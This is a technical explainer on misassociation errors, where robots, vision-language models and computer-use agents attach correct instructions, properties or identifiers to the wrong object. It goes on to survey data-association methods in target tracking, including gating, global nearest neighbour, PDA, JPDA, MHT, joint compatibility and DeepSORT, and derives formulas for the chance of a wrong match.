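# Misassociation errors in robots and computer-use agents

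## What counts as attaching information to the wrong object

A misassociation is an error in which a system attaches correct information, such as an instruction, property, measurement or name, to the wrong object. The error is hard to notice because the object is real and present, and the information and the object each look fine on their own. Radar engineers have long studied this problem as data association, which means deciding which measurement came from which object. *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1975) already treated it as a familiar difficulty. Robots and software agents that run on learned models now make the same kind of error when they lift the wrong cup or change the wrong record.

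Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot to bring the cup left of the kettle, meaning left from the robot's viewpoint. The blue cup on the left holds tea, and the white cup on the right holds descaling fluid. The robot registers the words correctly and detects both cups, but it attaches "left" to the wrong one and brings the white cup. Instructions often omit the viewpoint. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, one instruction for placing mugs uses "left" and "right" without specifying whose. *ARS* (2026), a paper on automatic scoring of robot behaviour, had to add that the directions are the robot's.

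A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Someone in an accounts office tells one to delete the invoice Norbury-0471, an accidental duplicate of an older bill. The agent instead deletes Norbury-0417, an invoice in the same list from the same supplier for almost the same amount. Norbury-0417 was the only record of money the firm still owes.

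### The definition

Suppose a system has a piece of information *x* and a set of candidates, the objects that *x* might belong to. The target *t* is the candidate that *x* does belong to. The system commits a misassociation when it attaches *x* to any other candidate *j*. A distractor is a wrong candidate that the system could plausibly choose. In the kitchen example, *x* is the instruction, *t* is the blue cup and *j* is the white cup.

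The definition requires that the object *j* is real, that the information *x* is correct, and that *x* fits *t* in a way that it does not fit *j*. Without the last condition, the definition would count some acceptable choices as errors. If the person had asked for any cup, the white one would have been a fair answer, apart from the descaling fluid. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into a test for robots. Every scene offers at least two goals that the robot could physically carry out, and exactly one matches the instruction, so a robot cannot reliably succeed without using the instruction.

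The closest published formula concerns properties. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a picture of several objects of one kind, such as a row of cups, and asks about a property of one of them, *t*, such as its colour. It counts a wrong answer as a "misbinding" when the answer equals the property *a*<sub>*j*</sub> of another object in the row, *j* ≠ *t*. The relation is the same as the one above, but the letters are swapped, because *t* is the object in the question and *j* is the object whose colour the model gives. If no cup in the row has that colour, the paper counts the answer as a hallucination instead.

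### Four forms

A system can apply an instruction to the wrong object, as in the kitchen example. This happens when it fails at grounding, which means finding the object a phrase refers to in an image or on a screen. Two kinds of learned model commonly do grounding. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs as built on already trained VLMs and working in a loop of moving, looking again and moving further. For software, *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes grounding as using an instruction and a screenshot to find the place to click.

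A model can also attach a property to the wrong object. Binding means keeping each property attached to the object that has it. Suppose a blue cup holds tea and another cup holds descaling fluid. If someone asks a VLM what the blue cup holds and it answers "descaling fluid", it has attributed the other cup's contents to the blue one. This error can cause harm even if no robot acts on it, because a person who believes the answer may throw away the tea or, worse, drink from the other cup.

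A tracking system can assign a measurement to the wrong track, which is its running record of one object's position, motion and identity. As *Tracking People in Highly Dynamic Industrial Environments* (2023) explains, tracking would reduce to estimating where each object is if every measurement arrived with the identity of its source. Cameras, radars and sonars usually deliver anonymous measurements, so the system has to work out the source as well. *State Estimation* (2026) calls this task trivial when there is a single object and hardly any chance of a false reading, and puts tracking many targets at the opposite extreme. For example, if the robot keeps a track for each cup and somebody slides the white cup to where the blue one stood, the robot might enter its next sighting of the white cup in the blue cup's track. It has then misassociated a measurement. If the track goes on following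 the white cup, engineers call the result an identity switch.

The fourth form concerns identifiers, such as names, record numbers and call signs. The accounts agent has the correct number, 0471, but attaches it to the row for 0417. Identifiers deserve separate treatment because they tend to outlast the action. The robot's error ends when somebody takes the cup back, but when a record or track has the wrong name, whatever the system later files under that name gets attached to it too.

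Philosophers reached a similar definition while asking which mistakes people can make about themselves. *IEM and Subjectivity* (2019) quotes Sydney Shoemaker's version, in which a speaker knows that some particular thing is F and wrongly says that *a* is F only because they mistake that thing for *a*. McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, follows James Pryor in distinguishing two kinds of mistake. In the first, an observer follows a woman's gaze, sees that she is looking at a barn, and mistakes her for Lisa. In the second, an observer smells a skunk, knows only that there is one somewhere in the garden, and picks the wrong animal. An identity switch resembles the first mistake, since the system takes a particular object in view for another. Assigning an anonymous radar return to the wrong object is closer to the second, since the system has detected only that something is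 there. Annalisa Coliva has objected that both mistakes rest on a false identity claim and so are one kind, while McGlynn defends the distinction, but the engineering definition does not depend on who is right.

McGlynn also discusses a complication that does matter for engineering. The woman may be a lookalike while the real Lisa happens to be looking at a barn somewhere else. The judgment is then true by luck, but the identification behind it is still mistaken. Similarly, a robot can measure the temperature of the white cup and record it under the blue one when both happen to be at 60 degrees. This is still a misassociation, because a measurement belongs to the object that produced it, whatever its value, and a test that scores only final answers won't detect it.

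### Errors that look similar

Several other failures can leave a person with the wrong cup or with none. The kitchen case separates them.

| Error | What happens in the kitchen | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misassociation | The robot has the instruction right and brings the white cup | Is the chosen object real, and is the information correct but right for another candidate? Yes |
| Missed object | The robot reports no cup left of the kettle | Did the system find the target at all? No |
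| Wrong class label | The robot labels the blue cup a bowl | Would the label be true of the other candidate? No |
| Invented object | The robot reaches for a cup that is not there | Is the chosen object real? No |
| Failed grasp | The robot reaches for the blue cup and drops it | Did the system choose the target? Yes |
| Misread instruction | The robot takes "left" to mean "right" and brings the white cup | Was the information still correct when the system used it? No |

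*Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters* (Li and Bar-Shalom, 1996) analyses a target tracker that always uses the measurement nearest to its prediction. At each update, the nearest measurement comes from the target, it comes from something else, or there is no usable measurement, which covers a miss. The second case is broader than misassociation because it includes noise and clutter, meaning unwanted returns from the surroundings. *DeepDA* (2019) likewise lists known targets, new targets and clutter as possible sources of a measurement. Noise doesn't come from any target, so a tracker that accepts it is closer to inventing an object than to confusing two. The effect on the track may be much the same, and formulas for wrong matches often count both errors together.

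Choosing the wrong object is easier to distinguish from handling the right one badly. Zhao and colleagues record separately whether a robot arm reaches the right object and whether it lifts that object. Reaching a distractor is a grounding failure, while reaching the right object but failing to lift it is a control failure.

Misreading an instruction is hard to tell apart from misassociation, since the robot ends up holding the white cup either way. In some of the failures that *GeoMind* (2026) describes, a robot found the correct reference object but carried out the wrong spatial relation, much as a robot might find a kettle and then go to the wrong side of it. *GeoMind* cautions that movements alone do not separate grounding errors from control errors. A written trace can help to show where the error occurred. In an example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), the instruction was to click the link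 to the left of "Side effects". The model named the correct link, "Interactions", and placed it on the left in its written reasoning, but then clicked a link on the right. This is some evidence that the model read the instruction correctly and made the error afterwards, though a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced the click. When a log contains only movements, the type of error often has to be recorded as "undetermined".

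*EgoSPARK* (2026) suggests that misassociation can occur even when detection is correct. This benchmark uses first-person video of hands, tools and the things they act on. It counts association errors only among participants that a model has located correctly and given the correct role, at moments when at least two interactions are in view. The seven models tested still placed between 3.1 and 7.4 percent of those participants in the wrong interaction.

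### Hard cases

Suppose the accounts agent selects the correct row but clicks a few pixels too low, on the next row's delete button. *GUI-Perturbed* records models that similarly identify the right element and then give coordinates for somewhere else. The agent's click counts as a misassociation, whatever the cause, because the software receives only a point on the screen, and a correct command has gone to a real object that should not have received it. A click on blank background doesn't count, and the distinction matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, hitting "Pay now" instead of "Review details" on an invoice page can start a payment, while hitting the background may do nothing.

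Distance in pixels is therefore a poor guide to whether a click went to the wrong element. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, count a click as correct if it has the same effect as clicking the intended element, even if it lands outside the benchmark's box for that element. For example, clicking the label beside a checkbox may tick the box. Conversely, part of the benchmark's box for a button may not respond to clicks.

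A robot that ignores its instruction and repeats a habit is harder to classify. Fang and colleagues gave VLAs new instructions in scenes familiar from training. One of the models, π<sub>0.5</sub>, often grasped at the object from its old task, and its grasps still centred on that object when it received no instruction. Pure habit is not a misassociation under the definition, because the robot doesn't attach information from the instruction to any object. Changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same tests for this. If the robot brings the white cup whatever anyone asks for, the instruction did not affect its choice. In practice, habit and the instruction can both affect behaviour. Under the new instructions, π<sub>0.5</sub>'s grasps fell partly around the newly named object and partly around the old one, so the words had some influence. A single wrong grasp may therefore be impossible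 to classify, and only a series of trials with different instructions can show how much is habit.

A request can also fit two objects equally. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) defines an instruction as ambiguous when more than one candidate in the image satisfies it, such as "take that mug" in front of two mugs. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that ambiguity depends on the instruction and the scene together, so a model can be confident about an ambiguous instruction. In its example, a surgeon asks for "the vial" when the tray holds a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic.

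In such a case the words pick out no target, so neither choice is a misassociation, and the error is choosing at all. The surgeon may have had one vial in mind, which is some reason to call the other one wrong, but a workable definition lets the target depend on everything the system can consult before it acts, including earlier conversation. If the surgeon mentioned the extract a minute ago, the extract is the target, and handing over the anaesthetic is a misassociation. If nothing settles the matter, the system should ask. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) reports a simulated household agent that failed to do so. It was told to fetch a "timekeeping device" when several objects qualified, and it picked one without asking, although it had a tool for asking the user.

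When several objects match an instruction and any of them would serve the purpose, an agent doesn't need to ask which one is meant, and none of them is a wrong choice. In tests on a code-hosting site, Yuan and colleagues found 193 instructions that matched several elements with the same effect, such as duplicate links to one page. The three models they tested often clicked a different copy from the one the benchmark had marked. They scored 28.5 to 35.2 percent when only clicks on the marked element counted as correct, and 90.7 to 100 percent when any click with the same effect counted. The two Norbury invoices are not interchangeable, even if they look alike in a list.

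An object and its parts are separate candidates when it matters to the task which of them the system acts on. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) uses "part" to mean a region of a larger object that people define relative to the whole, like the handle of a mug. It reports that a model asked to find the handle is likely to return the entire mug. This is imprecise but harmless if the robot only has to fetch the mug. If the instruction is to lift a hot mug by its handle, the handle and the body are separate candidates, and gripping the body is a misassociation between two parts of one object. On a screen, a row in an invoice list and the delete icon inside it overlap, but they are separate candidates if clicking the row opens the invoice and clicking the icon removes it.

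## How tracking systems match measurements to objects

A tracking system has to choose between candidate matches each time it receives a new batch of measurements, called a scan. It predicts where every tracked object should now be, rules out matches where the measurement is too far from the prediction, scores the remaining matches, assigns measurements to tracks, and updates the tracks. Tracking methods differ mainly in how they assign measurements and whether they commit to a single assignment.

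### The cycle, step by step

Suppose the kitchen robot keeps two tracks, A and B, for two cups that people are sliding along the counter. Its camera reports only positions, so the robot can't tell from a measurement alone which cup it came from.

The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's state from noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate of each cup's position and velocity, and a covariance matrix *P* that describes how large the errors in that estimate are likely to be and how they vary together. Between scans, the filter uses the estimated velocity to predict the cup's new position, and it enlarges *P* because someone may have sped the cup up or stopped it.

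When the measurements arrive, the system compares each one with each prediction. The difference in centimetres is a poor guide, since a miss of 10 centimetres is large for a track that the system knows precisely and small for one that it has not seen for a while. Trackers therefore use a squared statistical distance, often called the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*d*² = νᵀ*S*⁻¹ν

Here ν (nu) is the innovation, the measured position minus the predicted one, written as a column of numbers, and νᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. *S* is the covariance matrix of the innovation, which is the sum of the prediction's uncertainty and the sensor's, and *S*⁻¹ is its inverse. If the measurement were a single number instead of a position, *d*² would be the innovation divided by its standard deviation, then squared.

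For simplicity, let *S* be the same for both tracks, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. The camera reports two measurements:

| | Measurement 1 | Measurement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Track A | 10 cm away, *d*² = 1.0 | 14 cm away, *d*² = 2.0 |
| Track B | 12 cm away, *d*² = 1.5 | 28 cm away, *d*² = 8.0 |

The system then applies a gate, a threshold beyond which it refuses a match. If the errors are normally distributed and *S* gives their sizes correctly, the squared distance of the correct measurement follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each number in the measurement. For a position in two dimensions, a gate of −2 ln 0.01, or about 9.21, accepts 99 percent of correct measurements. Bar-Shalom and Tse used a 99 percent gate of this kind in their simulations. All four matches in the table pass this gate.

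The 99 percent is the share of correct measurements that fall inside the gate. The chance that a measurement inside the gate is correct can be far lower, depending on what else is nearby. A gate compares a measurement with one track, without testing whether it fits another track better.

The tracker then scores possible matches and assigns measurements to tracks, and the filter moves each track part of the way towards its measurement. If the prediction and the camera measurement are equally uncertain, the track moves halfway and its position variance halves. The variance shrinks by the same amount whether or not the match was right, because the formula has no term for a mistaken match. A track updated with the wrong cup's position therefore moves towards that cup while its variance falls. Bar-Shalom and Tse called the standard filter "too optimistic" for this reason.

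### Closest first or all together

The simplest rule gives each track its nearest measurement. In the example, both tracks would take measurement 1 and measurement 2 would go unused, which cannot be right if each cup produced one measurement. A slightly better rule pairs the closest track and measurement first, then removes both from the list. It pairs A with 1 at a distance of 1.0, which leaves B with 2 at a distance of 8.0, for a total of 9.0.

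Joint assignment, often called global nearest neighbour, chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Here it pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. This reverses both of the earlier pairs, although it gives track A the measurement that is further from it. The earlier rule favoured the closest pair because it did not include the resulting distance between the other track and its measurement.

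The number of possible pairings rises from two, with two tracks and two measurements, to more than 3.6 million with ten of each. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing without listing them all, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of tracks. It made joint assignment practical and is still the usual method for tracking people and vehicles in video.

*Beyond the Survey* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assignment algorithm minimises the total cost even when a match is physically unrealistic, so trackers add a threshold, called a gate, that removes such matches. A track with no measurement inside its gate continues on its prediction alone, with growing uncertainty, and an unmatched measurement may start a new track.

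This is sensible, but it can disguise a misassociation. Suppose the engineers tighten the gate to 95 percent, which in two dimensions means a limit of 5.99. Taking the closest pair first still matches A with 1, and the gate rejects the match between B and 2. The system reports that cup B has disappeared and a new cup has appeared, although the actual error was one wrong match. The tighter gate doesn't prevent that match, because the pair has the smallest distance in the table and would pass almost any gate.

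Adding up squared distances assumes that the two tracks' errors are independent, that the error sizes are known, and that each object gets at most one measurement. Comparing only the totals also leaves out the size of *S*, but this doesn't affect the comparison here because that size is the same for both tracks.

### Averaging over the pairings

The tracker chooses a joint assignment with a total of 3.5 over one with 9.0, but it would make the same choice if the other total were 3.6, and the updated tracks would not record how close the two were. Kirubarajan and Bar-Shalom write in *Probabilistic data association techniques for target tracking in clutter* that most algorithms that make a hard decision about a measurement's origin begin to fail as false alarms become more frequent. They also perform poorly on manoeuvring targets that the sensor often misses.

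Probabilistic data association (PDA), the method that Bar-Shalom and Tse introduced for a single target, avoids the decision. It calculates the probability that each measurement in the gate came from the target, and also the probability that none of them did. For measurement *i* the probability is

β*ᵢ* = *fᵢ* / (*b* + Σ*ⱼ* *fⱼ*)

where *fᵢ* is the likelihood of that measurement if it came from the target, Σ*ⱼ* *fⱼ* adds up the likelihoods of all measurements in the gate, and *b* stands for the possibility that none is correct. The probability of "none" is *b* divided by the same sum. The value of *b* rises when the gate contains many measurements for its area, and when the sensor often misses the target. The filter then moves the track according to the average innovation, with each measurement weighted by its probability.

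For track A alone, with the 99 percent gate and a camera that misses a cup one time in ten, the formula gives probabilities of about 0.59 for measurement 1, 0.36 for measurement 2 and 0.05 for neither. If no measurement in the gate fits well, the probability of neither rises and the track barely moves. Unlike a filter that simply picks the nearest measurement, PDA also increases the track's uncertainty when the measurements in the gate disagree.

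Bar-Shalom and Tse compared the two filters on a simulated target observed by two sensors that measured only angles. They ran 50 simulations of 100 samples each, and counted a track as lost if the correct measurement fell outside at least one sensor's gate for at least the last 20 samples. With an average of 2.25 false returns in the standard gate, the nearest-neighbour filter lost about 40 percent of its tracks, while PDA's position and velocity errors were only moderately larger than in a scene without clutter. PDA needed 1.8 times the computation of the standard filter when four measurements fell in the gate. These results come from one simulated problem, in which false returns followed the uniform distribution that PDA assumes. PDA also assumes known error sizes and a target that does not manoeuvre.

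PDA also assumes that false returns are scattered at random, but a second cup nearby produces a measurement at nearly every scan, close to its previous one. When PDA runs separately on each track, ignoring misses and false alarms, it gives measurement 1 a weight of 0.62 for track A and 0.96 for track B. These weights add up to well over 1, so the two filters are partly using the same measurement twice.

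Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) removes the conflict by calculating probabilities for whole pairings. With equal error covariances and no misses or false alarms, the likelihood of a pairing is proportional to *e* raised to minus half its total squared distance. For the two cups this gives

*e*^(−3.5/2) / (*e*^(−3.5/2) + *e*^(−9.0/2)) ≈ 0.94

for the pairing that joint assignment chose, and about 0.06 for the other. Track A therefore gives measurement 2 a weight of 0.94, and its weight on measurement 1 falls from 0.62 to 0.06. With more objects, the weight for a given match is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairings that contain it. The number of pairings grows so quickly that people have put a good deal of work into approximating these sums, including Baum, Willett and colleagues.

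When the sensor can miss objects or report false ones, JPDA's list also includes pairings in which a track has no measurement or a measurement belongs to no track. If no measurement fits a track, these pairings get most of the probability, and the track stays near its prediction. JPDA otherwise makes the same assumptions as joint assignment, and it requires estimates of how often the sensor misses objects and how often it reports false ones.

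The figure of 0.94 depends on the stated error sizes. If the real standard deviation is 20 centimetres instead of 10, every squared distance in the table should be a quarter as large, and the probability of the better pairing drops to about 0.67. If the engineers had entered 5 centimetres, the probability would have been above 0.9999. Joint assignment picks the same pairing in all three cases, as long as the gate allows the same matches. A badly calibrated tracker can therefore make good choices and still report useless probabilities.

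### Why averaging can merge two tracks

*Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence* (Blom and Bloem, 2000) describes JPDA as very effective with clutter and missed detections but prone to track coalescence. When objects come close together, JPDA can draw their tracks together until they follow nearly the same path.

In a one-dimensional example, the two cups stand 5 centimetres to the left and right of a mark on the counter, and the two tracks predict positions only 1 centimetre to the left and right of it. The standard deviation is still 10 centimetres. Matching left with left and right with right fits slightly better than crossing over, so it gets a probability of 0.55 and the crossed pairing gets 0.45. For the left track, the weighted average of the two measurements lies 0.5 centimetres left of the mark, which is closer to the mark than the track's own prediction. If the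 track moves halfway towards that average, it ends up 0.75 centimetres from the mark.

The other track does the same from the right. The tracks are now 1.5 centimetres apart instead of 2, although the measurements were 10 centimetres apart. At the next scan the two pairings are even harder to tell apart, and the tracks move closer again. If the cups later separate widely, a small remaining difference between the predictions can be enough to separate the tracks. Two tracks with identical predictions would stay together, because swapping the measurements between them would not change the total distance.

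JPDA's average position can be the best estimate if the goal is to minimise the expected squared error. Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang (2009), in *The probabilistic data association filter*, distinguish methods that minimise this error, which amounts to a soft decision, from methods that choose a single best hypothesis, which amounts to a hard one. If a cup is equally likely to be in either of two places, the point halfway between them minimises the expected squared error, but the cup is not there. This may be acceptable for pointing a radar, but it would be a poor place for a robot to close its gripper. Later versions of JPDA calculate the weights differently or aim at a different measure of error, and some take the position from the best single pairing while keeping the averaged uncertainty.

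### Keeping rival pairings until later

Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) delays the decision about which measurement belongs to which object. Donald Reid, then an engineer at Lockheed, set out the algorithm in *An algorithm for tracking multiple targets* (1979). In an interview (Chong and Reid, 2024), Reid recalled describing the idea to Bar-Shalom, who said it was reasonable. Reid also admitted that he had written only enough code to produce the paper's figures.

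A hypothesis in MHT is a complete account of where every measurement so far came from. Each new measurement may come from a tracked object, a newly detected object or no object (a false alarm), and a tracked object may go undetected. For the two cups and two measurements, these options allow 14 hypotheses after a single scan. To compute the probability of each one, the system takes the probability of the older hypothesis it extends and multiplies it by a factor for every match, missed object, new object and false alarm it adds.

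A later scan can reverse the ranking of two hypotheses, as an example with only the two full pairings, at 0.94 and 0.06, shows. By the next scan, the cups have moved apart, so each pairing has only one plausible continuation. The first pairing's predictions now miss the two new measurements by a total squared distance of 12.0, or 6.0 each, which is still inside the gate. The second pairing's predictions miss by a total of 2.0. Multiplying 0.94 by *e*⁻⁶ and 0.06 by *e*⁻¹, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the second pairing a probability of 0.90. A joint-assignment tracker would have discarded that pairing one scan earlier and could not recover it.

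The difficulty is that the number of hypotheses grows quickly. Even two possible pairings per scan give more than a million combinations after 20 scans. In the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019), Chee-Yee Chong, Shozo Mori and Reid describe the usual remedies. The system deletes improbable hypotheses, combines those with similar tracks, and splits the scene into clusters of objects that it can treat separately. In *N*-scan pruning, another common technique, the system finds the best current hypothesis and deletes tracks that don't share its ancestors from *N* scans back. This makes older decisions final but leaves recent ones open.

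Pruning brings back part of the risk that MHT was meant to remove. If the system deleted everything below 10 percent after the first scan, it would delete the pairing that the second scan supported. No threshold is safe in general, since an unlikely hypothesis can be the true one and the system cannot keep them all. *N*-scan pruning also works only if the evidence arrives within *N* scans.

Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) can resolve an ambiguous match only if later evidence distinguishes the hypotheses. Chong, Mori and Reid trace the early interest in MHT to naval surveillance in the 1970s, when sightings of ships were sparse and position alone often could not settle which ship was which. It was worth waiting for a sighting with some distinguishing feature. But if two identical cups slide side by side for a minute and then separate, their later positions may fit both histories equally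 well, and MHT can only report that the match is uncertain. A system that acts immediately on its best hypothesis also gains little from keeping the others, and AI agents that have to decide when to act face the same problem.

MHT needs no special rule for measurements or objects without a match, because its hypotheses already include false alarms and missed objects. The standard version assumes known models of motion and sensor error, objects that move independently, and at most one measurement per object in each scan. The last assumption can fail with an over-the-horizon radar, which may receive several returns from one aircraft because the signal travels by different paths. Conversely, two aircraft flying close together may produce a single radar return. Extensions of MHT handle both cases but require even more hypotheses.

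MHT also makes a hard choice, but later. The NATO lecture notes *Fundamentals and Advances in Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* describe it as looking for the best explanation of the data, then estimating the objects' paths as if that explanation were true. Because the best explanation can change from one scan to the next, the tracks on an operator's screen may suddenly jump or swap. Chong, Mori and Reid note that this display problem has received less attention than the algorithms.

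### Rejecting pairings together

All of these methods combine separate distances as if the underlying errors were independent, which may be fair for tracks A and B. The joint squared distance is then the sum, 3.5 for one pairing and 9.0 for the other. Both pairings pass, because the 99 percent limit for two positions (four coordinates) is 13.28.

If a moving robot is wrong about its own position, the error shifts all its predictions together and affects every match. *Data Association in Stochastic Mapping Using the Joint Compatibility Test* (José Neira and Juan Tardós, 2001) addresses this problem for robots that build a map while working out where they are on it.

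Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen and comes back, and the two cups have not moved. Its estimate of its own position along the counter has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and its camera locates each cup to within about 1 centimetre. It sees one cup 10 centimetres to the left of where it predicted and the other 10 centimetres to the right. Each error alone is unsurprising, because its variance is 10² + 1² = 101 and its squared distance is therefore 100/101, or about 1.0.

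The two together are nearly impossible. An error in the robot's own position would have shifted both cups the same way, and the camera is far too precise to account for the rest. The joint test puts both innovations into one column and uses a covariance matrix that includes the error they share:

ν = (−10, 10), *S* = [101, 100; 100, 101], νᵀ*S*⁻¹ν = 200

The limit for two numbers is again 9.21, so the test rejects the pair of matches. If the robot had seen both cups 10 centimetres to the left, the individual distances would have been the same, but the joint distance would have been about 1.0.

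Neira and Tardós search a tree of possible matches to find an acceptable set. The algorithm takes the measurements one at a time and tries each object that could match, and also tries leaving the measurement unmatched. It abandons a branch when the matches so far fail the joint test, or when the branch can no longer produce more matches than the best set already found. The search can be slow with many measurements, and the test is sensitive to the approximations needed when positions and sensor readings are not related linearly.

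The test can also miss wrong matches that agree with each other. Suppose the camera sees only two cups from the middle of a long row of identical cups 10 centimetres apart. If the robot matches each of them to its left-hand neighbour on the map, both innovations are 10 centimetres in the same direction. An error in the robot's own position would produce the same innovations, so the joint distance is only about 1.0 and the test accepts both matches. The test also works only if *S* includes the shared error. If the engineers leave it out, the test treats the innovations as independent and adds their distances like any other method.

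### Present practice with learned appearance

Trackers for ordinary video mostly use a simple version of this cycle. A neural network draws a box around each person or vehicle in each frame, and an assignment algorithm links the boxes over time. Ma and colleagues left MHT and JPDA out of their experiments because they consider them too computationally heavy for dense crowds. They write that researchers now concentrate on better detections and more informative costs, then use a fast assignment algorithm such as the Hungarian algorithm.

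*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) describes SORT, the tracker that served as the model for this approach. SORT predicts each box with a Kalman filter and scores a match by dividing the area where the predicted and detected boxes overlap by the total area they cover. The gate is a minimum overlap. An unmatched detection becomes a possible new track, which by default SORT accepts only after matches in three frames in a row. SORT drops an existing track after one frame without a match, so by default it loses track of objects that are hidden for longer.

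DeepSORT, its successor, adds appearance. A second network turns the image inside each box into a list of numbers, trained so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Each track stores several of these lists, and the appearance distance is the distance from the new detection to the most similar one. The cost of a match is

λ*d*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − λ)*d*<sub>A</sub>

where *d*<sub>M</sub> is the Mahalanobis distance, *d*<sub>A</sub> is the appearance distance, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The default is λ = 0. The statistical distance then serves only as a gate, and appearance alone decides between the candidates that pass it. In the kitchen, all four matches pass, so DeepSORT would pair the cups entirely by how they look.

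Adžemović explains why many later trackers dropped the Mahalanobis distance. A track that has gone unseen for some time has a large *S*, and dividing by it makes the track's distances small. If track B has been out of sight long enough for its variances to quadruple, and only measurement 1 arrives, the measurement's distance to B falls from 1.5 to about 0.4. This is less than the 1.0 for track A, so the tracker assigns the measurement to B. The full normal likelihood, which PDA uses, also penalizes a wide distribution. Here the penalty adds 2.8 to B's cost, so the measurement goes to A instead. Using the distance alone to compare tracks of unequal uncertainty causes this error, and DeepSORT reduces it by matching recently seen tracks first.

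How useful appearance is depends on which other objects are in view. Colour can identify a blue cup among white ones, but it can't distinguish the white cups from each other. *VLA-ReID* (2026), which deals with crowds of animals of the same species, describes this weakness in methods that compare detections and tracks pair by pair. It estimates the appearance that the detections in a frame share and suppresses it, so that the comparison relies on what remains.

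Recent trackers differ in how they combine the cues. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), which covers drone video, keeps the Mahalanobis gate but includes motion, overlap and appearance in the cost. It counts appearance only when a match passes both a spatial and an appearance threshold, so a weak resemblance cannot determine the match. *Does Appearance Help?* (2026) tests a combined cost for tracking pedestrians in three dimensions, and also a two-step version whose second step uses appearance alone to match whatever the first step left unmatched. The second step can recover a person who moved unexpectedly, but because it ignores position, two similar coats could be enough to cause a misassociation.

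In video, a moving camera again gives all the predictions a shared error. Before matching, most trackers estimate the camera's movement from the background and shift all the predictions to correct for it. In a test by Ma and colleagues on street scenes with pedestrians, this correction reduced identity switches from 729 to 448, with nearly all of the gain coming from sequences with a moving camera. The correction also made the tracker about 180 times slower.

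The same study suggests that better matching matters less than better detection. Replacing a weaker detector with a stronger one raised HOTA, a score that combines detection and association, by 41.3 percent on average, while adding a second round of matching raised it by 4.2 percent. SORT did about as well as many newer trackers with the same detections. These results are good evidence for prioritizing detection when improving a pedestrian tracker. They are weaker evidence about misassociation, because the comparison covers only one kind of improvement to matching, and because an average over thousands of boxes gives little weight to a rare swap between two objects that somebody needed to tell apart.

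Modern trackers also lack a sound basis for the gate value. Object detectors usually don't report how uncertain a box's coordinates are, so, as Adžemović notes, developers set the error sizes by rules of thumb. A limit of 9.21 therefore doesn't guarantee that 99 percent of correct measurements pass, and a minimum overlap or a maximum appearance distance offers no such guarantee either. Developers tune all these thresholds on recorded video. Ma and colleagues varied the matching threshold of five trackers on videos of dancers and found all five highly sensitive to it. The best setting for TrackTrack was between 0.90 and 0.95, but this range doesn't apply to the others because each tracker calculates its matching costs differently.

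## How likely a wrong match is and how much harm it can do

Even a tracker with well-tuned thresholds makes wrong matches when objects are close together. Its error rate depends on how crowded the scene is and how precisely it predicts the target's position. For the simplest matcher, which picks the candidate nearest the predicted position, these two quantities alone determine the error rate.

### The chance that the nearest candidate is wrong

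Suppose the kitchen robot expects the blue cup at one point on the counter but sees it a distance *r* away, because both the prediction and the camera are slightly off. Let σ be the standard deviation of the combined error along each axis, and let β be the number of other objects per square metre. If the errors are normally distributed, *r* has the probability density (*r*/σ²)*e*^(−*r*²/2σ²).

A circle of radius *r* around the expected point contains πβ*r*² other objects on average. If these objects lie scattered at random, the chance that the circle contains none of them is *e*^(−πβ*r*²). The robot picks the right cup when the circle is empty, so its overall chance of doing so is

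P(correct) = ∫₀^∞ (*r*/σ²) *e*^(−*r*²/2σ²) *e*^(−πβ*r*²) d*r* = 1 / (1 + 2πβσ²)

and the chance of a wrong match is

P(wrong) = 2πβσ² / (1 + 2πβσ²)

With 20 other objects per square metre, the robot picks a wrong one about 10 percent of the time if σ is 3 centimetres and 1.2 percent if σ is 1 centimetre. The formula is a special case of a result by Li and Bar-Shalom, in which the sensor never misses the target and the tracker has no gate.

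Crowding and blur affect the result only through the product βσ². Doubling σ quadruples the blurred area, which has the same effect as putting four times as many objects on the counter. No other combination is possible in this model, because β is a number per unit of area, σ² is an area, and a probability cannot depend on the unit of length. When the product is small, the error rate is nearly proportional to it.

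A gate barely changes these figures. In Li and Bar-Shalom's full formula, a 99 percent gate lowers the error rate at 3 centimetres from 10.2 to 10.1 percent, because most wrong matches involve objects close to the expected point. The gate helps more when the camera sometimes misses the target. If the camera misses the blue cup one time in ten, a tracker without a gate matches another object at every miss, and wrong matches rise to 19 percent. With the gate they rise only to 13 percent, because more than half of the misses leave no object inside the gate.

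Matching all the objects jointly roughly halves the error rate. Mori, Chang and colleagues studied this for missile defence in 1987 and 1988. Their *Tracking Performance Evaluation* gives the chance of a correct match as approximately *e*^(−πβσ²), which means 5.5 percent wrong matches at 3 centimetres. They simulated 100 tracks at a time, and the formula agreed well with the results until about half the matches were wrong. Beyond that point, joint matching did better than the formula predicted.

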